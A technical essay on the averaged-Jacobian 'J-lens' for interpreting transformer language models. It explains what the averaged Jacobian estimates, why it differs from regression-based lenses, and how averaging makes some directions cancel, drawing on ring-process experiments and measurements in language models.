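*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* avoids this problem by including the final scale in the unembedding before it compares models. Measuring changes in token scores still requires deciding how much each change should count. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all probabilities unchanged, and a large change in the score of a very unlikely token hardly affects the output. Weighting each token by its probability would correct for this, but the weights would depend on the prompt.

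Ostrow and colleagues compared singular values, and Yan and colleagues mapped energies. Both measures use the unweighted length of the later vector, so in a model with scales as uneven as Gemma-4-31B's, a few entries could determine both while having little influence on the model's predictions.

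## What quantity does the average Jacobian estimate?

The average Jacobian gives the mean first-order change in the later vector when we add the same tiny vector to the residual stream at one position in each context of a corpus and leave the rest of that layer unchanged. It generally differs from the matrix that best predicts the later vector from the earlier one, although some explanations of the J-lens treat the two as nearly the same.

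### The mean effect of a small change

Let $h$ be the source activation, $y$ the later vector, and $c$ everything else in the context that affects $y$, mainly the residual streams at the other positions of the source layer. Then $y = F(h, c)$, and the estimand (the quantity that an estimate aims at) is

$$\bar J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F(h,c)}{\partial h}\right].$$

Only the source layer stays fixed. Later layers can respond at every position from the source onward, and the derivative includes those responses.

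The text also stays fixed, because the corpus supplies every token. When a model generates its own text, a change that makes it choose a different next word can alter every word after it. The averaged Jacobian leaves out this effect. At later positions, it measures only how the change affects the model's processing of the fixed text.

Statisticians call this kind of quantity an average derivative effect. *Optimally weighted average derivative effects* (Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt, 2023) studies the general form $\mathbb{E}[w\,\partial F/\partial h]$, where the weight $w$ sets how much each case counts. For the J-lens, the corpus and the weighting of position pairs determine $w$, so a model has no unique average Jacobian. The English and Chinese lenses for Ministral-3-8B disagree because they estimate different quantities.

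Econometricians introduced average derivatives in the 1980s for index models, in which an outcome depends on many variables only through one weighted sum. Suppose a token's score is $g(\beta^\top h)$ for some direction $\beta$ and unknown curve $g$. The gradient is $g'(\beta^\top h)\,\beta$, so it always lies along $\beta$, and the mean gradient does too unless the slopes cancel. If they don't cancel, we can recover the direction exactly without knowing the curve, even if the slope varies greatly between contexts. Scores in a transformer depend on more than one direction, but the more closely a token's score follows this pattern, the more meaningful its lens vector is.

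### Why the best predictor is a different matrix

Take single numbers and let $y = h + 2c$, where $h$ and $c$ have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1 in every context, so the mean derivative is 1. The slope of the least-squares line for predicting $y$ from $h$ is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(y,h)}{\text{Var}(h)} = 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.$$

| | Using the mean derivative, 1 | Using the regression slope, 2 |
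|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error when predicting $y$ from $h$ | 4 | 3 |
| Estimated effect of raising $h$ by 1 with $c$ fixed (true effect: 1) | 1 | 2 |

The regression slope predicts better because a high $h$ usually comes with a high $c$. It overstates the effect of an intervention because raising $h$ artificially doesn't raise $c$. Econometricians call the difference omitted-variable bias. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an extreme case in which two entries of an activation are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first entry gives a slope of 1, even though changing that entry doesn't affect the output.

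In a transformer, activations at different positions come from the same text, so they are usually correlated. An activation that represents France may often occur in contexts where activations at other positions represent a request for a capital. A map trained for prediction can then turn "France" into "Paris", even if the later layers have not yet combined the two pieces of information.

The tuned lens has a predictive objective of this kind. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes it as training one matrix and offset per layer to match the model's final output distribution. Training therefore rewards using anything in the activation that helps predict the output, whether or not later layers use it. Gurnee and colleagues call this objective correlational rather than causal, and observed that the tuned lens skipped intermediate concepts and showed the eventual answer instead.

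Supporters of derivatives also argue that a derivative-based readout should stay closer to the current contents of the activation than a regression-based one. A regression map predicts what the model will probably represent by the last layer, given that it represents basketball now. The derivative measures the effect of slightly more "basketball". They reason that this change is too small to trigger the further processing that a strong representation of basketball would.

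This is right about processing that needs a large change, such as pushing a neuron past a threshold. But a derivative includes any later computation that already responds to small changes, such as the one that turns "France" into "Paris" in a sentence about capitals. Taking the derivative removes correlations with the rest of the context but keeps responses like this one at full strength. Averaging over contexts then dilutes them, because few contexts produce them.

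### When the two matrices coincide

Yan and colleagues connect the averaged Jacobian to least squares through an identity named after the statistician Charles Stein. Assume for now that the output depends on $h$ alone, so $y = f(h)$, and that $h$ has a smooth density $p$. In one dimension, integration by parts moves the derivative from the function to the density:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)], \qquad s(h) = \frac{p'(h)}{p(h)}.$$

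The boundary term disappears if $f(h)\,p(h)$ goes to zero at both ends. The function $s$ is called the score of the density and is unrelated to token scores. For vectors, the same steps give $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)^\top]$, where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$ and $s$ is the gradient of $\log p$.

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting it gives

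$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1} = W^*,$$

where $W^*$ is the matrix of the least-squares map. The averaged Jacobian and the best linear predictor are then identical, however curved $f$ is.

For any other smooth density, the score has an additional part $r(h)$, and the difference is exactly

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

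A difference requires both curvature and a non-Gaussian input. If $f$ is linear, the two matrices agree for every distribution.

The function $f(h) = h^3$ shows the size of the effect. Its derivative is $3h^2$, so the mean derivative is 3 for any distribution with mean zero and variance 1. The regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$, which depends on the tails. The last two columns of the table use a result by Hines and colleagues, who show that a regression slope is itself an average of derivatives, but with unequal weights:

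$$w(a) = \frac{P(a)\,(1-P(a))}{p(a)\,\text{Var}(h)}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid h>a]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid h\le a]\big),$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability that $h \le a$.

| Distribution of $h$ | Mean derivative | Regression slope | Weight at $h=0$ | Weight at $h=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.56 |

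For the uniform distribution, regression gives little weight to the outer values, where the cubic is steepest. For the Laplace distribution it gives them extra weight. Only the Gaussian has equal weights everywhere. (The uniform density stops abruptly at $\pm 1.73$, so the boundary term doesn't vanish and the formula with $r(h)$ doesn't apply to it directly.)

Economists usually use Stein's identity in the opposite direction. They observe outcomes but can't differentiate the process that produced them, so they estimate the density and obtain the average derivative from that. This requires the derivative of the density, and *Identification and Estimation of Optimal Continuous Treatment Effects* (2026) explains that estimating it is an ill-posed problem, in which small errors in the data can cause large errors in the result. Unmeasured causes could also introduce error, and *A sensitivity analysis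 for the average derivative effect* (2025) develops bounds on its size. Neither problem affects the J-lens, because backpropagation differentiates the model exactly with everything else held fixed.

Gurnee and colleagues' template lens extends the J-lens to words that span several tokens. It uses the identity as economists do, to estimate a mean gradient from correlations. For each of about 12,700 words, an AI model wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the overall mean, and multiplied by the inverse covariance. If activations were Gaussian and alone determined the probability of the next word, the result would point along the mean gradient of that probability. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds. They also acknowledge that the template lens shares some of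 the tuned lens's problems, which we would expect of an estimate based on correlations.

### Activations are not Gaussian

Ostrow and colleagues object that the Gaussian theorem doesn't apply to transformers, because massive activations and other outliers make the hidden states far from Gaussian. A simplified normalisation shows how much this can matter. Suppose one entry $h$ of the hidden state is 1,000 at the first of 128 positions and 0 at the others, and the later layers receive $h/\sqrt{1+h^2}$. The derivative is practically zero at the first position and 1 at the others, so its mean is 0.99. The regression line passes through an output of 0 at $h=0$ and about 1 at $h=1{,}000$, so its slope is about 0.001.

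Given this objection, the Gaussian theorem can't justify treating the averaged Jacobian as a least-squares map. The averaged Jacobian is still the mean effect of a small change, because that interpretation doesn't require a Gaussian distribution.

Yan and colleagues anticipated part of this by including the exact bias term, which they measured at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Both the non-Gaussian bias and the error due to curvature fell as the source layer approached the target. They suggest that large biases explain why J-lens readouts fail in early layers. However, fewer layers remain after a late source, so the remaining function is probably closer to linear, and that alone would shrink both errors. The trend therefore doesn't show that late activations are closer to Gaussian.

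Texts of limited length from a finite vocabulary can produce only finitely many activations, so strictly speaking they don't have the density that the identity requires. One can fit a smooth density to the activations, but the identity then depends on how the function behaves between activations that real texts produce.

### The output depends on more than one activation

A more basic problem is that Yan and colleagues define their target $y$, the average of the present and future final-layer vectors, as a function $f(h)$ of the source activation alone. The passport example contradicts this because the activation at "blue" was the same in both versions of the prompt, but its effect on the final position depended on which object the later text mentioned.

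Averaging $y$ over the contexts in which $h$ occurs still gives a function of $h$ alone, $m(h) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid h]$, but backpropagation doesn't compute its derivative. If $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian in the example $y = h + 2c$, the expected value of $c$ given $h$ is $0.5h$, so $m(h) = 2h$. Stein's identity applies to $m$, so its mean derivative equals the regression slope, and both are 2. The averaged Jacobian is still 1, because backpropagation holds $c$ fixed, while the slope of $m$ includes the average change in $c$ that accompanies a change in $h$.

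Even perfectly Gaussian activations wouldn't make the averaged Jacobian equal to the least-squares map from $h$ to $y$. Regressing $y$ on both $h$ and $c$ would give the correct coefficient of 1, but this is impractical in a transformer because $c$ includes the vectors at all the other relevant positions.

The formula for the total error also needs correcting. Yan and colleagues add two squared errors:

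$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \lVert W^* - \bar J\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term, the error of the best linear map, is a squared distance between output vectors. The second is a squared distance between matrices, whose entries are output per unit of input. If we express $h$ in units ten times smaller, the entries of both matrices shrink tenfold and the second term falls by a factor of 100, while the first doesn't change. The sum therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units for $h$.

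Weighting the matrix error by the covariance of the activations solves this. If we use $\bar J$ with the best possible offset, the mean squared error is exactly

$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \text{tr}\big[(W^*-\bar J)\,\Sigma\,(W^*-\bar J)^\top\big].$$

In the example, this gives $3 + (2-1)^2 = 4$, the error in the table above. Because of the weighting, a small matrix error can also dominate the total if it lies along a direction with very large variance, such as a massive activation.

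### The gap measured in language models

Guo and colleagues compared regression coefficients with mean derivatives in four models. The inputs were features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break an activation into a sparse combination of learned directions. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer in eleven kinds of task, such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They grouped prompts with the same task, answer and length, and regressed the log-probability on each feature's strength at the final position.

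They prove that exactly three things can make the change implied by such a regression differ from the mean first-order effect of an intervention. The first is the kind of error in the cubic example, which they call the Stein residual. The second is omitted-variable bias, as in $y = h + 2c$. The third arises only when the size of the intervention varies between prompts.

| Model | Mean derivative as a share of the regression coefficient (median) | Correct sign for removing a feature, using gradients | Correct sign, using regression |
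|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The regression coefficients were thus typically 20 to 35 times too large as estimates of the effect of steering. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable bias were each comparable in size to the coefficient. When the researchers steered the models by small steps, the median ratio between the measured effect and the mean derivative was 1.00 in all four models. When they steered at five times a feature's maximum observed strength, the two differed by more than half for most features.

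The success rates for regression are below 50 percent partly because a prediction of zero counts as an error. The regression uses only the final position, so it predicts no effect for a feature active only at earlier positions. Each regression also has a single input and at most eleven prompts. A map that uses the whole activation would account for other features at the same position, so these ratios can't be applied directly to the tuned lens. They do show that confusing association with effect can cause very large errors in real models.

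Guo and colleagues also prove that the observed activations and outputs alone cannot determine the derivative along a direction in which the activations never vary, because two functions can agree on every observed activation and still have different slopes in that direction. In the introduction's example, the two prompts have activations $(1,2)$ and $(1,-3)$. Only the second entry varies, so comparing their outputs cannot show the effect of changing the first. Backpropagation can still compute that effect.

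### Jumps and very steep slopes

The step function $\mathbf{1}(h>0)$ is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so its mean derivative under a standard normal distribution is zero. The slope from regressing it on $h$ is $\mathbb{E}[h\,\mathbf{1}(h>0)]$, which equals the normal density at zero, about 0.40.

This doesn't contradict Stein's identity, which requires a function without jumps. *Precise Asymptotics of Non-Convex M-Estimators* (2026) proves an extended version in which the covariance includes a jump term in addition to the mean derivative. In one dimension, each jump adds its height times the density at that point, here $1 \times 0.40$.

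Here the regression slope describes the effect of a small intervention better than the mean derivative does. If we add a small amount $\delta$ to every input, a fraction of about $0.40\,\delta$ crosses zero, and the mean output rises by that amount. The mean derivative implies no change. When a function has jumps, the mean of its derivatives differs from the mean effect of a small change, and the averaged Jacobian estimates only the former. In transformers this matters mainly for expert routing.

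Decision trees, a common prediction method, are an extreme case. They can predict accurately, but the functions they fit consist entirely of flat pieces and jumps, so Hines and colleagues call trees poorly suited to estimating average derivatives.

Attention and feed-forward layers are smooth but can be steep, which makes the average Jacobian hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 over an interval 0.001 wide, centred on zero. The slope there is 1,000, and a standard normal input falls in the interval with probability 0.0004, so the true mean derivative is 0.40. In a sample of 1,000 independent contexts, there is about a two-in-three chance that none falls in the interval, which gives an estimate of 0. If exactly one does, the estimate is 1. The median derivative is zero in practically every sample. Steep regions like this could explain the heavy tails in measured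 Jacobians. If they do, removing extreme samples would also remove part of the quantity we want to estimate.

### Averages of layers don't multiply

Within one context, the chain rule lets us multiply the Jacobians of successive layers. Multiplying their average Jacobians, however, does not generally give the average of the product. In the earlier example of two attention heads that are active in the same half of the prompts, the route's average strength is 0.5, but the product of the heads' average weights is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

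In general, if $A$ and $B$ are the Jacobians of the earlier and later layers,

$$\mathbb{E}[BA] = \bar B\bar A + \mathbb{E}\big[(B-\bar B)(A-\bar A)\big].$$

The last term is a covariance between layers. It is zero if the layers vary independently, which is unlikely when both respond to the same text. The identity path of the residual stream makes the relative error smaller. If each of the two layers also passes the original change through, the derivative through both is $(1+1)^2 = 4$ in half of the contexts and 1 in the rest. The mean is 2.5, compared with $1.5^2 = 2.25$ for the product of the averages.

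The J-lens includes these covariances because it backpropagates through all later layers before averaging. Multiplying averaged next-layer Jacobians would leave them out, and so would estimate a different quantity even with unlimited data. Similarly, for three layers, multiplying the two successive least-squares maps gives the least-squares map from the first layer to the last only if the error in predicting the last layer from the middle one is uncorrelated with the first layer.

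The same issue arises when an intervention depends on the prompt, which Guo and colleagues identify as the third source of error. Steering with a fixed vector $\delta$ has a mean first-order effect of exactly $\bar J\delta$, but when a concept is ablated, the amount removed depends on how strongly the concept is present. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in half of the contexts, where the output responds to it at a rate of 2, and a strength of 0 in the others, where the response rate is 0. Removing it lowers the output by 1 on average, but multiplying the mean strength of 0.5 by the mean response rate of 1 gives a fall of only 0.5. The average Jacobian can therefore give the wrong effect for ablation, even on average and to first order.

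### The missing constant

Around an activation $h_0$, the first-order approximation to the later vector is

$$F(h,c) \approx Jh + \big(F(h_0,c) - Jh_0\big).$$

The J-lens formula omits the constant in brackets, which Hernandez and colleagues did include in their maps for individual relations.

For the two prompts in the introduction, the constants are $(-2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and their mean is $(0.5, 0)$. The averaged matrix alone gave $(2.5, 2)$ and $(-2.5, -3)$. Adding the mean constant gives the true outputs, $(3, 2)$ and $(-2, -3)$. But the first column of the matrix is still wrong for both prompts, and has the wrong sign for prompt B. A map can therefore reproduce every observed output and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention.

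Leaving out the constant adds a third term to the error formula for a single linear map. With $\mu$ the mean activation, the mean squared error of $\bar Jh$ as an estimate of $y$ is

$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \text{tr}\big[(W^*-\bar J)\,\Sigma\,(W^*-\bar J)^\top\big] + \lVert \mathbb{E}[y]-\bar J\mu\rVert^2.$$

Adding the offset $\mathbb{E}[y]-\bar J\mu$ would remove the last term, but an offset isn't obviously desirable in a readout. Before normalisation, it adds the same amount to a given token's score for every activation, so it can favour common words regardless of what the activation represents. The tuned lens has such an offset. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and that removing the offset made its readouts almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions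 in those layers therefore came from the offset.

Without a constant, $\bar J h$ still has an exact meaning. If we add a small multiple $\varepsilon h$ of the activation to the residual stream in other contexts drawn from the corpus, their later vectors change on average at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(h'+\varepsilon h,\,c')\big]\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = \bar J h,$$

where $h'$ and $c'$ are the activation and surroundings in those other contexts, and $F$ has no jumps. The unembedding then converts this rate into changes in token scores, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. The readout therefore ranks words by how much a little of this activation would promote them elsewhere, which need not match what the model goes on to do with it in its original context.

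## Which directions survive averaging, and which cancel?

Suppose a feature raises a token's score by 1 in some contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest. If it raises the score in 87.5 percent of contexts, its average effect is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. If the split is even, the average is 0, so the effect doesn't appear in the averaged Jacobian even though the feature changes the score by 1 in every context.

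Text can easily produce such reversals. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", where the model has to process every later statement differently. Their theory describes which directions survive averaging and which cancel.

### Magnitude and two kinds of coherence

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 at the source layer, and let $K(c,\tau)$ be the local Jacobian in context $c$ at lag $\tau$. The vector $K(c,\tau)v$ is then the response to a small change along $v$. The theory averages over lags first and contexts second:

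$$G_c = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}K(c,\tau), \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_c\,G_c.$$

The size of the averaged response splits into three factors:

$$\lVert Jv\rVert = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K(c,\tau)v\rVert}_{\text{magnitude}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K(c,\tau)v\rVert}}_{\text{lag coherence}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\lVert Jv\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}}_{\text{context coherence}}.$$

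Each denominator cancels the term before it, so the equation holds for any set of matrices. The magnitude is the typical size of a response. Lag coherence measures how closely the responses at different later positions agree within one context, and context coherence measures how closely the averages over those positions agree between contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1, because the average of several vectors can't be longer than their average length.

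The largest singular value of $J$ is the largest value this product takes for any direction. Each further singular value is the largest among directions perpendicular to the ones already found. A small singular value can therefore have quite different causes:

| Direction | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Strength in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak everywhere | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
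| Strong, but reverses from token to token | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Strong, but reverses between contexts | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The averaged matrix can't distinguish these cases, but a second average can. The image lens in *JLD* averages $K^\top K$ instead of $K$. For a direction $v$, this gives

$$v^\top\,\mathbb{E}[K^\top K]\,v = \mathbb{E}\lVert Kv\rVert^2,$$

the mean squared response, which can't cancel because squares are never negative. For the feature in the opening example it is 1 whatever the split. One set of directions chosen this way for all images lost a median of only 5.0 percent of the sensitivity that the best directions for each individual image would capture. But squaring discards the direction of the response, so this average shows how strongly the later layers react to a change and not which words the change promotes.

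Context coherence also has a simple interpretation in terms of pairs. If $c$ and $c'$ are two contexts drawn independently, then

$$\lVert Jv\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\,\langle G_c v,\, G_{c'}v\rangle.$$

When all responses have the same length, the square of the context coherence is the mean cosine similarity between the responses in two random contexts. For the feature with an 87.5 percent majority, this similarity is $0.75^2$, or about 0.56. An estimate from a limited sample stays above zero even when the responses are unrelated, because it also compares each response with itself. With 1,000 contexts, the measured coherence would then be about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03.

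Large responses affect the mean more than small ones. If a direction has an effect of +1 in nine contexts and −20 in a tenth, the mean is −1.1, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten contexts. This is one reason to leave attention sinks out of the average. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the reference code for the J-lens does this by skipping the start of each prompt.

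How cancellation is divided between lag coherence and context coherence depends on the order of averaging. Suppose a direction's effects at two successive lags are +1 and −1 in one context, and −1 and +1 in another. Averaging over lags first gives zero in each context, so the cancellation counts as low lag coherence. Averaging over contexts first gives zero at each lag, so the same cancellation would count as low context coherence. The product of the three factors is the same either way.

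### A strong direction need not explain much variance

Researchers often look for important directions by asking which ones account for most of the variance in a model's activations. The averaged Jacobian doesn't answer that question. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two perpendicular directions, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the Jacobians

$$K(c,\tau) = s\left(e_1e_1^\top + \xi_c(-1)^\tau e_2e_2^\top\right),$$

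where $s$ is a positive number and $\xi_c$ is +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the others. Both directions have the same magnitude, $s$. The effect of $e_1$ is always the same, while the effect of $e_2$ reverses at every token and between contexts. Only $e_1$ survives in the average.

If the activations have a variance of 0.01 along $e_1$ and 1 along $e_2$, the only surviving direction, $e_1$, explains about 1 percent of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises its share to about 99 percent without changing any Jacobian, because the Jacobians describe what later layers do with an activation, not how much activations vary in each direction.

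Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be built by adding a small number of J-lens vectors with positive weights. They found that it accounts for at most about 10 percent of activation variance. Ostrow and colleagues call this finding consistent with their theory, but 90 percent would be equally consistent, so the finding doesn't support the theory.

The J-space also isn't the same as the leading singular directions. If $\sigma_i$, $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the singular values, input directions and output directions of $J$, the lens vector for a token with unembedding row $w$ is

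$$J^\top w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i^\top w)\,v_i.$$

Each token's vector is therefore a mixture of input directions. A direction contributes more if it survives averaging and if its output points towards that token.

A direction with a small singular value in the averaged matrix $J$ can still dominate the lens's output if activations vary widely along it. The contribution of direction $i$ to $Jh$ has size $\sigma_i\,|v_i^\top h|$, where $v_i^\top h$ is the activation's component along that direction. A singular value of 0.1 and a component of 50 give a contribution of 5, while a singular value of 1 and a component of 2 give a contribution of 2.

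### Hidden states on rings

To test the theory on features whose magnitude and coherence they could set in advance, Ostrow and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state is visible only through the symbols it emits. Their model has three independent hidden features, each at one of several positions on a ring. At each step, a feature either moves a fixed distance around its ring, sometimes with a small random drift, or jumps to a random position. The persistence $\lambda$ is the probability that it doesn't jump.

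Each token reveals the positions of all three features with probability 0.2 and is otherwise blank. Each ring has eight positions, so the vocabulary has $8^3 + 1 = 513$ tokens, including the blank. Because of the blanks, a model has to use earlier tokens to track the state. If every token revealed the state, earlier tokens would add no information and the derivatives between token positions would be zero.

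For context coherence, the researchers added a key to some features and reduced those features' rings to two positions. The key is a visible symbol, +1 or −1, attached to every token. If the previous token's key is −1, the current token shows the opposite of the feature's true position. The same displayed position can therefore have opposite meanings in different contexts, but a model can always recover the true position by reading the previous token's key.

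The best possible predictor for this process is a Bayes filter, which keeps a running belief about each hidden feature. A revealing token replaces the old belief, and the new one then fades and rotates until the next reveal. For a feature without a key, the derivative of the belief $\tau$ steps later with respect to the revealed position is

$$K(c,\tau) = \alpha^{\tau+1}A_\tau,$$

where $A_\tau$ is 1 until the next reveal and 0 afterwards. The complex number $\alpha$ shrinks the belief by a factor $|\alpha|$ at each step, which depends on persistence and drift, and rotates it by the angle $\theta$ that the feature moves per token. No further reveal occurs within $\tau$ steps with probability $0.8^\tau$. Summing the average over a long window of lags gives the feature's singular value:

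$$\sigma = \frac{|\alpha|\,r}{|1-re^{i\theta}|}, \qquad r = 0.8\,|\alpha|.$$

Rotation makes the denominator larger because successive responses point in different directions and partly cancel. A key multiplies the result by the difference between the share of contexts with unflipped symbols and the share with flipped ones. The researchers varied one factor at a time:

| Factor | Setting for the three features | Theoretical value of the factor |
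|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Persistence of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.82, 1.23 and 1.50 |
| Lag coherence | No turn, quarter turn and half turn per token | 1, 0.35 and 0.24 |
| Context coherence | Symbol flipped in 0, 12.5 and 50 percent of contexts | 1, 0.75 and 0 |

The last two context settings are the two cases from the opening example. Measurements on the filter matched the formulas.

### What the transformers learned

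Ostrow and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of each process. They trained eight models per task with slightly different settings. The models predicted about as well as the filter. For each model, they computed an averaged Jacobian over 64 lags and compared its singular directions with the directions that represent the three hidden features. Source layer 0 is the token embedding, and source layer 1 is the residual stream between the two layers.

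The theory predicts only the order of the features in a transformer, because the transformer's lens measures changes in token scores, while the filter's lens measures changes in probabilities. The predicted order by magnitude was correct in every model. The predicted order by lag coherence was correct in every model at layer 0 and in all but one at layer 1.

The formula also predicts how persistence trades off against rotation. A feature that doesn't rotate should need a persistence of only about 0.65 to be as strong as one that makes a quarter turn per token and has a persistence of 0.95. The researchers trained 220 more transformers to find where the two features in such pairs are equally strong. The measured points differed from the prediction by up to about 0.07 in persistence, in opposite directions at the two source layers.

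The results for context coherence were less clear. The features again appeared in the predicted order, but several singular directions represented something else, such as the key or whether the current token was blank. The transformer's context coherence was much higher than the filter's value of 0 for the feature flipped in half of the contexts, and lower than the filter's for the other two features.

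Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards extracting information that doesn't depend on context. The choice of direction could also explain the high coherence at layer 1. The filter's derivative is taken with respect to the symbol as shown, which may be flipped, but the method they describe for the transformer finds each direction by regressing activations on the hidden state itself. If the first layer has already used the key to undo the flip, a change along that direction represents the same change in hidden state in every context. Coherence would then be high because the context-dependent step happens before the source layer and so isn't part of the Jacobian.

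This can't explain the high value at layer 0, where no computation has taken place. But a symbol that is flipped half the time carries no information about the true state on its own, so the regression at layer 0 may return mostly noise.

These experiments show that when features are known and independent, the three factors can predict which ones an averaged Jacobian ranks first. Language models have far more features, and nobody has set their coherence in advance. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four language models and found that they differed across contexts, but did not measure the coherence of particular concepts.

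Their lags also start at 1, so they exclude the source position. The standard J-lens includes that position, where the identity term in the Jacobian passes every direction through unchanged in every context. A direction can therefore appear in the standard lens even if its effects on later tokens cancel completely.

### Which target positions to include

Gurnee and colleagues tried separating an activation's effect on the current prediction from its effects on later ones. Their self-only variant keeps only the source position as a target and blocks attention between positions, which makes it closer to the logit lens. Their future-only variant keeps only later targets, to isolate what an activation makes available to later text.

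An example from *R-lens* illustrates why later targets matter. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the J-lens finds "basketball" at the token "Jordan" in a middle layer. The word would make little sense right after "Jordan", but the model has to predict it four tokens later. A derivative restricted to the current position gives such a word little weight.

Although Gurnee and colleagues describe their main results as robust to the choice of target, their self-only variant scores only slightly better than the logit lens. This suggests that most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from later positions. The tests may understate the value of the self-only variant, however, because they count a success at any layer. The logit lens can often recover the right word near the end of the network, so a self-only lens that recovers it earlier scores no higher.

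Including all targets can hide effects that change over time. Suppose a model has planned the last word of a line of verse. A direction representing this plan might lower the word's score at the current position and raise it at the end of the line. Adding the two effects could make the plan look weak, even though each would be clear in the variant that isolates it.

For models that read both images and text, the average also depends on how the different kinds of token are weighted. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives each kind of source token (image, text and formatting) equal weight, so that the most numerous kind can't dominate the average. It restricts the targets to text tokens, where a readout in words is most meaningful.

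### Frequency-weighted lenses

A plain average over lags favours effects that stay constant. In signal processing terms it is a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that can favour other rates of change:

$$J^{\omega} = \mathbb{E}_c\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}e^{-i\omega\tau}K(c,\tau).$$

At $\omega = 0$ this is the ordinary average. At $\omega = \pi$ the weights alternate between −1 and +1, so an effect that reverses at every token adds up instead of cancelling. Replacing $\theta$ with $\theta-\omega$ in the formula for the singular value gives the strength of each feature in the ring process. For a persistence of 0.9, the larger of each feature's two singular values is:

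| Feature's movement per token | $\omega = 0$ | $\omega = \pi/2$ | $\omega = \pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Quarter turn | 0.40 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| Half turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.23 |

Each lens favours the feature that moves at the same rate as the lens. The trained transformers showed the same pattern, although the published comparison uses only one model per layer and rescales the theoretical curves to fit.

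Ostrow and colleagues hope that such lenses could separate fast-changing information, such as syntax, from slow-changing information, such as a document's topic, but they haven't tested this on a language model. Grammar doesn't repeat at fixed intervals as a rotating feature does. A noun may come one word after its article or four, and an effect with a variable lag has no single frequency. The weights also don't improve context coherence. If a direction has opposite effects in two equally common kinds of context, it cancels at every frequency.

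### Is cancellation a benefit?

Gurnee and colleagues average to isolate the model's general disposition to say a word. The theory supports this reason, since a direction that promotes the same word in every context has high context coherence. Ostrow and colleagues also use lag coherence to explain why the J-lens shows a topic that Claude was told to concentrate on while it worked on something else. The topic stays the same at every token, so its effects add up. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the lag coherence of the topic's direction.

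A concept that many different computations use can still have low coherence, because its effect can differ between them. Averaging can then understate the concept. Suppose that every response to a "France" direction has a component of 0.3 towards the word "France" and a component of 0.95 towards something specific to the prompt, such as "Paris" or "French". If the specific components are unrelated, they cancel and the average keeps only the 0.3. The average still links the direction to "France", but with less than a third of the strength of an equally large direction that always promotes one word.

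Averaging loses the most information about computations that depend on context by design. In the ring process, an optimal predictor uses the feature that is flipped in half of the contexts just as much as the other features, because it can always look up the key. But the filter's averaged Jacobian gives this feature a strength of zero, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the filter ignores it.

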